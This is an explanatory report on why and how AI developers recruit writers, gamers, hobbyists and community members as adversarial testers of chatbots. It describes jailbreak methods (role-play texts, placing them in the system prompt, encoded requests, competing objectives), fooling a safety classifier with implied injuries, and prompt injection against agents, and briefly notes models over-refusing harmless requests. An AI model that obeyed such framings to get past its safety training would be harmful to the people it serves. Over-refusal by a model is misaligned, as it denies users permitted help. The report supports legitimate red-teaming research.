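# Recruiting non-engineers as adversarial testers of AI systems

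## What is adversarial testing of AI, and who has usually done it?

Red teaming, also known as adversarial testing, means deliberately trying to make a system fail, to learn how it fails before others do. Companies that build AI chatbots red-team their own models, and government institutes, academic laboratories and hobbyists red-team them too. Engineers and security specialists are the obvious people to hire, but some developers and evaluators also recruit people because they write well, play a lot of games, or belong to an online community whose members trade ways of tricking chatbots. These recruiters expect that many language model failures have little to do with engineering, so engineers are not especially well placed to find them.

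### From war games to chatbots

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, which ran military simulations for the US government, used red for the Soviet Union, and by the 1960s the US military was using the term "red team". Red teams had to think like the opponent and find faults in their own side's plans. After the Yom Kippur War of 1973, which Israeli analysts had failed to foresee, Israeli intelligence set up a unit to challenge the prevailing view, a job that, like the red teams' work, did not require a programmer.

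Computer security took up the idea in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. In the 1990s, organisations hired "tiger teams" of experts for similar work. Most of this work now required technical training, though one branch, social engineering, consists of fooling people through phishing and impersonation.

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI without a military or security background had heard of red teaming, according to Majumdar and colleagues. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red teaming exercise until then. A US executive order on AI then mentioned the practice eight times, defining it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

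Majumdar and colleagues regret that red teaming has shrunk from an exercise in critical thinking, which should question a project from its conception, to a search for flaws in finished models. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or use red teaming data. They object to the idea of a threat that red teaming inherited from the military, a hostile person trying to break the system, because it leaves out the harm a model can do to someone using it normally, for example by repeating a racial stereotype. Both criticisms bear on who should do the testing. Security engineers are trained to imitate attackers, but probably not ordinary users such as a lonely teenager.

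### What language models changed

Flaws in conventional software tend to come from isolated mistakes, such as failing to check what a user types into a form, and a small change to the code often fixes them. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these with the flaws of AI models, which developers often cannot predict, explain or patch. The means of attack has also changed, since a person attacks a chatbot by typing sentences, which anyone who can write can do.

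Adversarial testing is difficult because there are so many possible prompts. One researcher interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues described the space of prompts as every possible combination of text, far too many for anyone to try. Testers want good coverage, meaning the share of a system's failure types that testing has found. A failure type is a class of failures with a common cause. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red teaming, describes a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface" as the main aim of the practice. But nobody has a list of the failures not yet found, and a large set of bad outputs can contain very few types. Another interviewee said that BeaverTails, a popular set of harmful questions, contained more than a hundred harmful actions, most of them rewordings of the same thing.

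The same message can also get a refusal on one try and a full answer on the next, because a chat model builds its reply piece by piece and usually chooses among likely pieces partly at random. Interviewees described attacks that worked once and then stopped working. Testers therefore often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as producing the failure the tester sought. The judge may be a person, a keyword search, or another language model (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Comparison requires valid measurement*).

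The judge also has to decide what counts as a failure. This is less clear with chatbots than in a security test, where the attacker either got into the database or did not. One interviewee, who worked abroad, could not tell whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the local law differed from the law at home. Others were unsure whether printing Ed Sheeran's lyrics on request breaches copyright, or whether a reply with invented, useless bomb instructions is dangerous.

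Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, call risks "dissentive" when people dispute their definition and seriousness, as with hate speech, and "consentive" when they are unwelcome in any context, as with leaks of private data. Of the 104 research papers in their survey, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones. They think dissentive risks get too much of the attention. One could also conclude that if most red teaming depends on contested judgements, it matters a good deal who makes them, and training in software does not settle who that should be.

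### Safety training, and ways around it

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. At that stage it has no particular tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Developers then train it further on sample conversations, some of which show a refusal. They also have people compare pairs of answers and adjust the model towards the kind those people prefer, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Many developers then add filters, which are separate programs that check the user's message and the model's reply.

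The training makes a model more likely to refuse harmful requests but doesn't guarantee that it will. The model can still answer a harmful request that looks unlike the training examples, and it can refuse harmless ones. Feffer and colleagues cite work on models that refused to give information on buying a can of Coke.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training or filters should prevent. The tester typically starts with a request the model would refuse and changes its wording or setting until the model complies, sometimes over several turns of conversation.

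In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. This matters most for agents, which are AI systems that can act through tools such as a browser or a code shell, because an agent that follows instructions on a web page can send files to a stranger. Some people use the term more loosely. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for an academic workshop, applies it to a game in which players coax a secret password out of a chatbot. The player is the attacker in that game and doesn't need to hide any instructions.

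Security professionals define a breach as someone reading secret data, altering a system or its data without permission, or putting a service out of action. A harmful output may involve none of these. For example, a chatbot that encourages a distressed user to hurt himself harms a person without anyone gaining unauthorized access. The two categories can overlap, as when a model breaches confidentiality by reciting private records from its training data.

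Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming should become part of security red teaming, since real attackers target the weakest point, whether it is a model or ordinary software. Their opponents want separate institutions because they think fitting AI red teaming into security would hold back a young field. Sinha and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument where breaches are concerned. For harmful outputs, however, they advise security teams to consult psychologists or sociologists about psychological and social harm, and chemists or virologists about weapons. So even a strong case for the security approach leaves room for people from outside security, although the ones they name are all professionals.

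### Who counts as a non-engineer

A non-engineer tester is someone chosen for something other than training in software, security or machine learning. A programmer would qualify if a company recruited her for her short stories. The term covers four groups, which discussions of red teaming often treat as one.

Lay people, who have no special qualification, include crowdworkers, whom companies pay by the task through online platforms, and visitors to public events. People with a craft, such as writers and gamers, have a practised skill that may carry over to testing, like sustaining a character or looking for loopholes in rules. Members of a community know things from belonging to it, such as a dialect, a religion, a forum's slang or an insult that an outsider would miss. Domain experts have professional knowledge of a risk area, such as medicine or biology, and can tell whether an answer about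 a toxin is accurate. It makes sense to count domain experts separately, because evidence that doctors find dangerous medical advice is not evidence about gamers.

Published classifications make it hard to tell what background or knowledge testers have. Feffer and colleagues sort the teams in their 2024 case studies into handpicked experts, crowds and language models, with no separate category for a craft or a community. Zhang and colleagues list contracted experts, permanent employees, volunteers, crowdworkers and end users. These categories mostly describe how people came to the work and include little about what they know.

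### Who has done the testing

The 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises: tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, plus the DEF CON event. Lay people took part from early on, but crowdworkers had only roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task, and people at a live event could complete only one task. Experts faced fewer limits on time and computing, and some got versions of a model with the safety guardrails removed. Two of the six reports mention red teaming that lasted six or seven months before release. Because their sessions were short, crowds drifted towards whatever kind of harm was quickest to produce, and harder areas may have gone untested.

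Majumdar and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that most company employees who red-team have limited proficiency in linguistic, sociocultural, historical, legal or ethical matters. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of organisations, includes people at outsourcing firms who test other companies' systems for technical risks, and a four-person team whose members each watch for a different set of keywords.

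The most detailed account of red teamers comes from 22 interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues. Every participant had a computer science background, including the one high-school student. Fifteen were PhD students, and only three came from industry. Twenty treated red teaming as a search through possible prompts. Nineteen studied single messages, and only three looked at longer conversations. None had worked with an expert from outside computer science on red teaming specifically, although one said the field "could naturally collaborate with humanities and social science scholars". He also said that rewriting prompts does not contribute much in terms of technology, which suggests why such collaboration had not happened.

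The interviewers found participants through public datasets and research papers, starting with the most downloaded and cited, so one would expect most participants to be computer scientists. The study covers people who build the data that others test with, so these figures don't show what share of all red-teamers are engineers. Two participants took up the subject because of what users were posting online. One had seen Reddit users share their conversations with ChatGPT, and the other had found an anonymous forum where people discussed how to "tame" a chatbot. The second participant's team then collected and studied the forum's posts, so in that case users had attacked the chatbot before the researchers got involved.

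Who can test also depends on permission. One interviewee's laboratory lost access to OpenAI's models because its red teaming had produced harmful content, in breach of the terms of use. A safe harbour is meant to prevent this. It is a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith within stated rules. A bug bounty, which is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reporting flaws in line with published rules, partly serves the same purpose.

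Much of the published work now involves no human attacker. In automated red teaming, software, usually another language model, writes and refines the attacks. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 exercises and methods and classes 190 as automated and 38 as manual. These counts cover only published work, and companies do not disclose all of their testing, so the balance in practice could be quite different.

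### One name for many exercises

In 2024 Feffer and colleagues concluded that "red teaming" had no agreed scope, structure or standard of success. Of the six exercises they studied, some had a narrow goal, such as finding risks to national security, and others just looked for "harmful" behaviour. Some took one round and others many. Only three published any examples of what the testers had found, and none led to a decision against releasing the model. There was also no consensus on who should do the testing. In every case, red teaming found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, but they thought that offering it as an answer to every risk came close to "security theater".

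Later reviews mostly agree. Michael Feffer's 2026 review found testers ranging from crowdworkers to licensed professionals, engagements from thirty minutes to two weeks, and instructions from a single line to several hundred words. Feffer also led the earlier review, so this one is hardly an independent check on it. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) cites a comparison of the security and AI literatures that called red teaming of generative AI "fragmented". Better corroboration comes from Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft, who found that even "attack success rate" means different things across studies, and sometimes within a single study.

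Differences in instructions can change results. In the 2026 paper, Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five real exercises with human testers, rewrote them for different risks, and gave them all to the same automated attacker. Across 22,500 attacks, success rates were higher with instructions that included examples of harm and lower with those that defined harm. The experiment cannot firmly isolate the cause, because it used only five source texts and these differed in several ways at once. People may also respond to instructions differently than a model does. Still, the results are a reason not to compare a crowd with a team of experts when the two had different instructions.

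None of the six cases in the 2024 survey used a crowd of testers with open-ended instructions and greater resources. The survey suggested that such a crowd might explore a wider range of risks, because testers would have no reason to settle for the harm that was quickest to find, but that experts would still need to evaluate the results.

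## Who are the testers without engineering training, and what are they asked to do?

Writers are the best publicly documented group of non-engineer testers. Several companies have advertised for them, and a 2022 project led to a research paper and an account by a firm that supplied testers. Hobbyists mostly started testing on their own initiative, and the main source on them is a single interview study. OpenAI has explained how it chooses the outsiders it invites. There is very little evidence on gamers and members of online subcultures.

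### Writers hired to fool a filter

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to find out how reliable it could make a system if even one failure counted as a catastrophe. One language model, trained on fan fiction, read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A second model, the classifier, scored how likely it was that a character was injured in the new sentence, and the system threw out any sentence that scored too high. Testers had to write story endings that contained an injury the classifier would miss. Redwood chose injuries because people without expertise can recognise them.

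Redwood found contractors through the freelancing site Upwork, the data-labelling company Surge AI, and a Facebook post. More than a hundred people labelled text for the project, but 25 of them produced over 95% of the labels. The journalist Kelsey Piper also organised a party to collect more examples.

The contractors' definition of an injury included illness and death. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and either new or worse than the story had suggested so far. Contractors typed a short story and its ending into a web page and saw the classifier's score. They could submit the story if the score was below 5% and they believed the ending contained an injury. According to Surge AI, simple tricks such as euphemism failed from the start, and its testers did better when they implied an injury or described it figuratively.

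Redwood then retrained the classifier on these examples, in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote examples by hand. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those examples. In the third, contractors rewrote stories with a tool that highlighted the words most likely to affect the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. Partway through each round with human writers, Redwood swapped in a retrained classifier, so that the testers had to look for new ways to fool it.

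Ziegler and colleagues found that contractors needed an average of 20 minutes to find a miss by the original classifier without the tool, and 13 minutes with it. For the final classifier, the times were 44 and 26 minutes. Training on the testers' finds had therefore roughly doubled the time needed to find another miss, although the 44-minute figure is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval runs from 31 to 67). Retraining made no visible difference on ordinary stories, where every version of the classifier missed only two or three of 2,447 injuries. Contractors could still find misses by the final classifier, so it was not safe.

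The failures the contractors found tended to be borderline, especially against the stronger classifiers. When Redwood's own researchers used the tool, they found more blatant failures involving direct injuries, which Ziegler and colleagues attribute partly to the researchers' different rules of thumb. This is a rare direct hint that technical staff may do better than hired testers, but the evidence is weak because Redwood did not give the two groups the same task under the same conditions, and the researchers belonged to the team that had built the classifier.

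Not all of the contractors were writers. Surge AI says that the people who did best had a background in creative writing, some understanding of AI and the patience to keep attacking the model. It gives no figures, and it sells this kind of labour. It also says it returned "tens of thousands" of examples, but the paper's datasets contain fewer than 10,000 attack examples that people wrote or rewrote. Surge may have counted other labelled text as well. Redwood could not report what the contractors earned, because it had contracted the work to a third party.

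### What the adverts offer, and what others require

July AI, a San Francisco start-up building a data marketplace, has advertised for "writers, storytellers, and creative thinkers" to test the newest model from a leading laboratory, which it did not name. It offered $30 to $70 an hour for 15 to 40 hours a week over four to eight weeks, or $1,800 to $22,400 in total. Remote workers had to be US citizens.

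In another advert, on a website for people in creative jobs, July AI promised "No Previous Tech Experience Needed" and offered $30 to $50 an hour for work in October and November. It wanted creative writers, copywriters, journalists, editors, designers and marketers. Applicants had to submit two sample prompts, and those hired had to follow a non-disclosure agreement. Such agreements may be one reason the public knows so little about what hired writers find.

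Neither advert is dated, and an advert only shows whom a company wanted, not whom it hired. In *Prompt Attack Researcher* (2026), Claru calls a background in security or in attacks on machine learning ideal, but also reports "strong hires from journalism, law, and creative writing". It doesn't say how many such people it hired or how they performed.

Other employers want technical skills. Trajectory Labs, a start-up that works with leading AI companies, lists essential requirements in its advert *AI Red Teamer* that include successful jailbreaks of frontier models, scripting in Python and basic use of the command line. Applicants play a game in which they jailbreak a model. The company does not ask for a degree, so a hobbyist who learned to script alone could get the job, but someone who cannot script would not qualify, even if they were good at jailbreaking.

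OpenAI's *Red Team Specialist*, a staff post that focuses on cyberattacks, pays $198,000 to $320,000 a year plus equity. July AI's top rate would come to about $146,000 for a full year at 40 hours a week. But the jobs are different. OpenAI's specialist has to probe the model by hand, build automated tests, analyse the results statistically and judge whether a model would really help an attacker, while July AI's writers mainly have to come up with prompts.

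### Hobbyists

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed 28 people who had been attacking language models for *Summon a demon and bind it*, in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. The researchers first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each of them to suggest others.

The participants in Inie and colleagues' study included an artist, a game designer, an inventory worker at a cannabis farm and someone who was out of work. But most of the job titles were in software, research or security, and the employers included Microsoft and Google. Eight participants had doctorates, two had stopped at high school, and another had dropped out of community college. To protect people's identities, the researchers did not match job titles to individuals, so readers can't tell whether the artist attacked models differently from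 the engineers.

Most participants did this in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Some also worried about harm, and one wanted the public to understand that a clever opponent could break these systems immediately, whatever the companies believed. The community-college dropout said he wanted somebody to hire him to do it, and another participant had enjoyed seeing a post about ChatGPT reach 100,000 people.

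A single attack usually took between 15 minutes and an afternoon. Participants borrowed freely from each other on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack, and one compared the exchange to improvised comedy, in which people keep playing with the same idea. Members of companies' professional red teams also relied on Twitter to collect methods, so a hobbyist at that time could influence a company's testing without being recruited.

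Inie and colleagues sorted what they heard into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. According to *LLM red teamers*, Dolan's (2025) summary for the psychology news site PsyPost, some rely on persuasion, some on imagined worlds, role-play or genre conventions, and others on computer code or changes to the model's settings. Novelists and programmers would each have an advantage with different ones.

Nanna Inie, the study's lead author, told Dolan that traditional cybersecurity experts "had very little advantage" in this new field. Her opinion deserves some weight because her team had watched many of these people work. But the study did not measure success rates, and it selected people who were already prominent for their jailbreaks, whatever their profession. Inie and colleagues describe the participants as expert users. The interviews suggest that people can become expert by practising on chatbots,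 but the interviews can't show how a typical security engineer would compare with a typical writer.

### Outsiders whom OpenAI invites

OpenAI has used outside testers since 2022, when it released the image generator DALL-E 2. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company picks them. Its own staff first list the risks they want to examine. For each risk, they ask what could go wrong, who might be harmed and who might cause the harm. They base the list on the abilities they expect the model to have, problems with earlier models and how people are likely to use the new one. They then look for testers suited to examining those risks, and the testers may later narrow or widen the list.

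The mix of testers therefore changes with the product. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the risk that a model might act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading images and bias. Ahmad and colleagues say the ideal group may vary in professional background, education, gender, age, location and language.

Most of the testers OpenAI describes are domain experts, such as the scientists who examined how well its o1 models could plan biological experiments. Some of the criteria for choosing testers could also let in lay people. *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), OpenAI's summary of its approach, lists knowledge of a region's politics and the languages a person speaks as examples of useful perspectives, and neither requires a professional qualification. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations,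 testers' varied voices and accents helped the company check whether the model worked equally well for different speakers.

Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models give more sophisticated answers, testers will need more knowledge to judge whether an answer is dangerous. They also expect that more robust models may take more effort to jailbreak. The need for knowledge is a good reason to hire chemists to assess answers about chemistry, but chemists aren't necessarily the best people to get those answers out of a model trained to refuse. A company could give the two jobs to different people.

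### Gamers and online subcultures

OpenAI, July AI and Claru do not list gaming experience or subculture membership among the things they look for. Trajectory Labs comes closer, because it values people who have entered jailbreaking competitions, but it still requires them to know Python.

*Organization Matters* reports the nearest documented case, drawing on interviews with 17 people involved in red teaming in China. One of them, who worked for an outsourcing firm, said his company looks for "high-quality users", places them among its professional testers and gives them the disruptive tasks. The interviewers describe these users as particularly aggressive. The published interview does not show whether any of them were gamers, where the company found them or what they discovered.

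There is good evidence that companies look for writers, but hardly any that they look for gamers as such. Some companies may well recruit gamers without saying so. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) complain in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* that far too little is known about red teaming work of any kind. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, still treats the choice of participants as an open question.

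### Who does the work inside organisations

The Chinese interviews show more clearly how testing fits into a workplace. Of the 17 people interviewed for *Organization Matters*, five tested their own company's systems full-time, three were engineers who tested alongside their main job, and two worked for outsourcing firms. The others were five university researchers, a product manager and an outside expert in risk and crisis management. Their average age was 26, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year.

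In-house testers tended to specialise. Two looked for racial and religious bias, and another tested a system for online shopping. The outsourced testers tested whatever the client brought. Engineers who doubled as testers were also involved in repairs. One, who worked on a fashion app, said her team met each day to decide who would attack which part, and afterwards recorded where the faults were and how to fix them.

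The drawback of this closeness, one university researcher said, is that testers who know how developers trained a model look for the flaws they expect from that training and become less creative. If he is right, a company might benefit from testers who know little about its model, whether or not they are engineers.

Companies also gave the work to people with little experience for reasons other than wanting a fresh perspective. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers who defended the system. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. *Organization Matters* attributes such arrangements to the low standing of red teaming within organisations.

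Experts also don't always get work that requires their expertise. A patient writer could probably have done much of what the specialist in crisis management was asked to do. He received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and by firms that monitor the internet, and had to write prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any of them. His manager told him to use his imagination, since the engineers would already have fixed anything people had documented online.

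### A session from start to finish

Suppose a company hires a novelist to test whether its chatbot will refuse to support violence, one of the questions Ahmad and colleagues suggest for testers. Procedures differ between companies, but their published accounts show roughly what she would do.

A tester starts with written instructions. At OpenAI, these may describe the model, its known weaknesses and its safeguards, and explain which risks matter most and how to record results. The company often lets testers try whatever they like when it wants to discover new risks, but it may specify the topic and the kind of attacker to imitate when it wants to check a known risk. July AI expects its writers to follow exact criteria for each attack.

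The company also has to decide which version of the model the novelist will test. A version with safety training and filters makes sense, since her task is to find ways around them. A biologist testing what the model is capable of might learn more from a version without them. The novelist would probably type into an ordinary chat window, or into a tool that displays several replies side by side. OpenAI lets some testers connect their own programs directly to the model, but that doesn't help someone who can't code.

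July AI has its testers build a scenario over a series of prompts and advises them to draw out as detailed a reply as possible. Testers may not need to plan their attack in advance. The hobbyists whom Inie and colleagues interviewed mostly worked out their strategy during the attack, and they stopped when the output seemed good enough.

In *Red teaming* (2025), a blog post by Mindrift, a company that recruits people for AI training projects, a quality checker called Nicole says that contributors "really struggled" with playing a villain. Novelists may have practised portraying malice convincingly, though Mindrift does not compare writers with anyone else.

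Ahmad and colleagues then ask testers to report the prompts and replies, the type of problem, and a severity rating with reasons. July AI also wants steps to reproduce the problem and any ideas for fixing it, which is a lot to expect of someone with no technical experience. Claru has its testers log failed attacks as well as successful ones. Without the failures, nobody can calculate an attack success rate. Most of the hobbyists had no system for logging their attacks, and several told Inie and colleagues that they ought to keep better notes.

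Someone other than the tester usually grades the result. At OpenAI, staff check whether a company policy covers the example and, if so, whether the model's reply breaks it. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable, and the company decides when they do.

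Redwood's figures suggest how often graders and testers can differ. Its contractors were supposed to submit only stories they believed contained an injury, yet only 46% of the handwritten examples in the training data are labelled injurious. In the final tests, two people labelled each story separately. They disagreed on 0.4% of ordinary stories and 10.2% of those that testers had written to fool the classifier. Some gap is to be expected because most ordinary stories contain no injury to argue about, but testers who search for the edge of a rule will also produce many cases that the rule does not clearly settle.

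The company can use the examples that survive to retrain the model, as Redwood did. It can also use software to generate more examples from them, though with some loss of quality. GPT-3 turned Redwood's 1,492 handwritten training examples into 12,514 paraphrases, but labellers marked only 21% of these as injurious.

OpenAI turns some of the testers' findings into automated tests. Before DALL-E 3 was released, testers found gaps in its defences against misleading, sexual and self-harm images. Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI used GPT-4 to generate more requests from the testers' prompts. The company then used GPT-4 to check whether the system refused each forbidden request, or rewrote it enough, before DALL-E 3 drew anything. OpenAI can repeat such tests on later versions without bringing the testers back.

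Developers do not always fix the problems that testers find. Eleven interviewees in *Organization Matters* said that red teaming began only after developers had built the software, when changes are expensive. One outsourced tester recalled his boss hinting that the team should let the defenders win. Another said that his team, while testing a weather prediction system, found a way to pause the sensors connected to the AI. He said the managers were furious and ordered the team to stop the attacks.

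## Why might a writer or a gamer find failures that an engineer misses?

Companies that advertise for writers rarely explain why they expect a writer to find anything new. The argument for recruiting them draws on five assumptions, about how models learn, what safety training leaves out, who can recognise a harm, what people learn from games, and how outsiders search. A reader can accept some of these and reject others, and a few are stronger reasons to hire other kinds of people.

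### Models learn from human writing

A language model learns from stories, arguments, manuals and forum posts, so the words around a request affect the reply. A threat usually leads to another threat in a crime novel but to something calmer in the transcript of a helpline call, and a model that has learned from both will tend to continue the same threat differently depending on which the conversation resembles. Later training teaches the model to follow instructions, including instructions to play a part. Someone who can set a scene, keep a character consistent over twenty messages and judge which request would seem natural next can therefore influence the model's replies without knowing anything about the software. Several of the strategies that hobbyists described to Inie and colleagues work this way.

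A little wordplay is sometimes enough to make a model fail. At the 2023 DEF CON event, the organisers gave models an imaginary credit card number to keep secret, and a student got one to reveal it by creating confusion about names. Cybernetic Forests' *Cultural Red Teaming*, an essay by an artist who exhibited at the event, describes the incident.

People who are good at influencing readers may not be good at influencing models, because a model can react to things that no reader would care about. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested 30 attack methods on models that included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests from the two companies' own red teaming. One attack, a role-play text from a website where hobbyists shared jailbreaks, failed on all 32 requests when it was sent to GPT-4 as an ordinary message. The same text worked on 53% of them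 when the researchers put it in the system prompt, a set of instructions that a developer gives the model before the conversation starts. A novelist would have no particular reason to think of moving the text there.

Role-play also worked much better on some models than on others. The most successful text from the website worked on 75% of the requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. Claude even refused a harmless request when it came inside one of these role-plays. So a developer who knows about a literary trick can defend against it, if clumsily. Anyone can copy a role-play text that works, so a company might need a writer only to invent new ones.

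### Safety training covers what its authors imagined

Developers can only write training examples for attacks that somebody has thought of. If engineers do most of that thinking, the examples will probably reflect what engineers imagine, and a poet or a teenager will probably think of different attacks. Wei and colleagues' well-known theory of why safety training fails supports part of this argument.

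One of the two causes Wei and colleagues propose for these failures is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a message that makes these aims conflict. For example, the message may set conditions on the form of the reply that an ordinary refusal would break, so the model must either ignore the conditions or drop the refusal. To check that such conditions made attacks succeed, the researchers reversed them in one attack, and its success rate on GPT-4 fell from 25% to zero.

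The other cause is mismatched generalisation. A model's initial training text is far larger and more varied than its safety training, so the model can understand requests in forms that safety training never covered. Wei and colleagues wrote harmful requests in a standard computer encoding that most people cannot read. GPT-4 answered 34% of them and Claude v1.3 answered 38%, compared with 3% and 0% of the same requests in plain English. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, answered only 3% of the encoded requests, mostly because it couldn't understand them.

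This is good evidence that safety training has gaps, but not that writers are better than engineers at finding them. Encoding a message is something an engineer would try. The attacks that the three researchers designed from their theory also worked better than the hobbyists' texts. Their strongest attack, which combined several simple methods, worked on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude v1.3. It did about as well on 317 further requests that they had not looked at while designing their attacks. For each of the original 32 requests, at least one method worked on each model.

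The comparison isn't quite fair to the hobbyists. Nobody adapted their texts to Claude or to the particular request, and versions of several of the researchers' methods had already circulated online. Wei and colleagues also counted any answer that addressed the harmful request as a success, even if it was inaccurate.

They could test their theory only indirectly, because companies do not publish the details of their safety training. The theory has lasted fairly well but is still not settled. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) described the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood and called the two causes a prominent hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) claims to confirm mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model can resist individually. If safety training handles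 combinations worst, a writer and an engineer working together might find an attack that neither would find alone.

### Some harms are visible only to people who know the community

Testers can report only the failures they notice. If a chatbot repeats an insult that only members of one forum would recognise, an engineer from outside the forum could trigger it many times without reporting it, because the reply would look normal to them.

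One of the systems at the DEF CON event failed to treat caste in India as a form of discrimination. Cybernetic Forests cites this as the kind of failure that a wider range of participants can find, and adds that its author, whose background matches that of most white American engineers in San Francisco, was the worst audience for the exercise.

According to Gillespie and colleagues, social media platforms at first relied on their own engineers and other employees to judge harmful content, and often underestimated the harm done to women, ethnic minorities and people with stigmatised sexual or gender identities. Their essay doesn't measure how often AI red teams do the same. But the categories of harm and the companies' workforces are both very similar, so the precedent is a decent reason to expect the same problem in AI testing.

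This supports recruiting people for what they know, which has little to do with whether they can program. Avijit Ghosh, whom the essay credits with the caste example, is an AI researcher. A company whose engineers came from many countries and backgrounds might get much of the benefit without hiring lay testers. Such knowledge is also narrow. Someone who knows the slang of one gaming forum will recognise its insults but may be no better than an engineer at recognising those of a religious sect. To get good coverage, a company would need many such people and would first have to know which communities to ask.

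### Gamers look for what the rules allow

People who play video games seriously often look for things that the rules permit but the designers did not intend. Speedrunners, who compete to finish a game as fast as possible, can spend months looking for a wall that a character can walk through. Gamers are used to spending hours, unpaid, trying an odd action, seeing what happens, changing one detail and trying again. AI systems also have rules, such as a content policy, a filter, or a list of tools that an agent may use, so a recruiter might reasonably hope that these habits carry over to testing them.

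There is very little evidence that gaming skill carries over to testing AI systems, since hardly anyone has documented gamers working as testers. The skill gamers are assumed to bring, finding what the rules permit but the designers did not intend, is close to a definition of hacking, which security engineers do for a living. A gamer might have an advantage over an ordinary programmer, but it is hard to see why she would have one over a penetration tester, whose job is to break into clients' systems with permission. Games also tend to be more predictable than chatbots. A glitch in a game will usually work again if the player repeats the same moves, but an attack on a chatbot may not, so it is harder to learn from each attempt.

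People who are good at finding loopholes may also exploit the rules of the test itself. Players at the DEF CON event had 50 minutes at a laptop to earn points by completing tasks, and a leaderboard ranked them. The organisers treated everyone as a new player in each session, so someone could work out successful attacks over several sessions and then repeat them all quickly in the next one. Cybernetic Forests reports that players did this. They were at a hacker conference, so the habit may have come from hacking rather than gaming, but either way it raised their scores without uncovering anything new about the models. The scoring also gave everyone else a reason to repeat known attacks, because inventing new ones took time. A company that hires people for their skill with loopholes should expect some of them to look for loopholes in how it pays them.

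### Outsiders search differently

The most general assumption is that people trained in the same field tend to try the same things and get stuck in the same places, so someone from another field may succeed simply by starting with different ideas. This would apply to writers and gamers even if they had no special talent for manipulating chatbots.

The best-known evidence comes from science contests. *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2010) studied InnoCentive, a website where companies offer cash prizes for solutions to scientific problems, most of which their own laboratories had tried and failed to solve. Contestants solved 49 of the 166 problems. The researchers surveyed people who had submitted solutions and analysed 320 replies, 39 of them from winners. Each person rated how far the problem lay outside their own field on a scale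 from 1 to 7, and each additional point raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. Nearly three quarters of winners had based their entry at least partly on a solution that they or someone else had already developed, which fits the idea that outsiders succeed by bringing a tool from one field to another.

The effect is small and somewhat uncertain. It was no longer statistically significant when Jeppesen and Lakhani excluded people who had worked in teams, though they attribute this to the smaller sample. They found a larger advantage for women, whom they regard as outsiders to the scientific establishment, but only seven of the winners in the survey were women.

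These outsiders were also far more educated than the general public. Of the people surveyed, 65% had a PhD and another 19% had some other advanced degree. A physicist who solves a chemistry problem is an outsider in a fairly limited sense, and her closest equivalent in AI testing would probably be a linguist or a psychologist. The study therefore supports recruiting experts from unexpected fields more than it supports recruiting gamers.

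Two features of the contests make the result even harder to apply to red teaming. Companies mostly posted problems that their own scientists had failed to solve, so the study can't show how outsiders would compare on problems that insiders find easy. If the result carries over, it suggests bringing in outsiders after the engineers have finished, to look for failures they missed. The companies also defined in advance what counted as a solution. In red teaming, people often disagree about whether a reply is a failure, and graders may reject an outsider's unusual find.

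### Does diversity beat ability?

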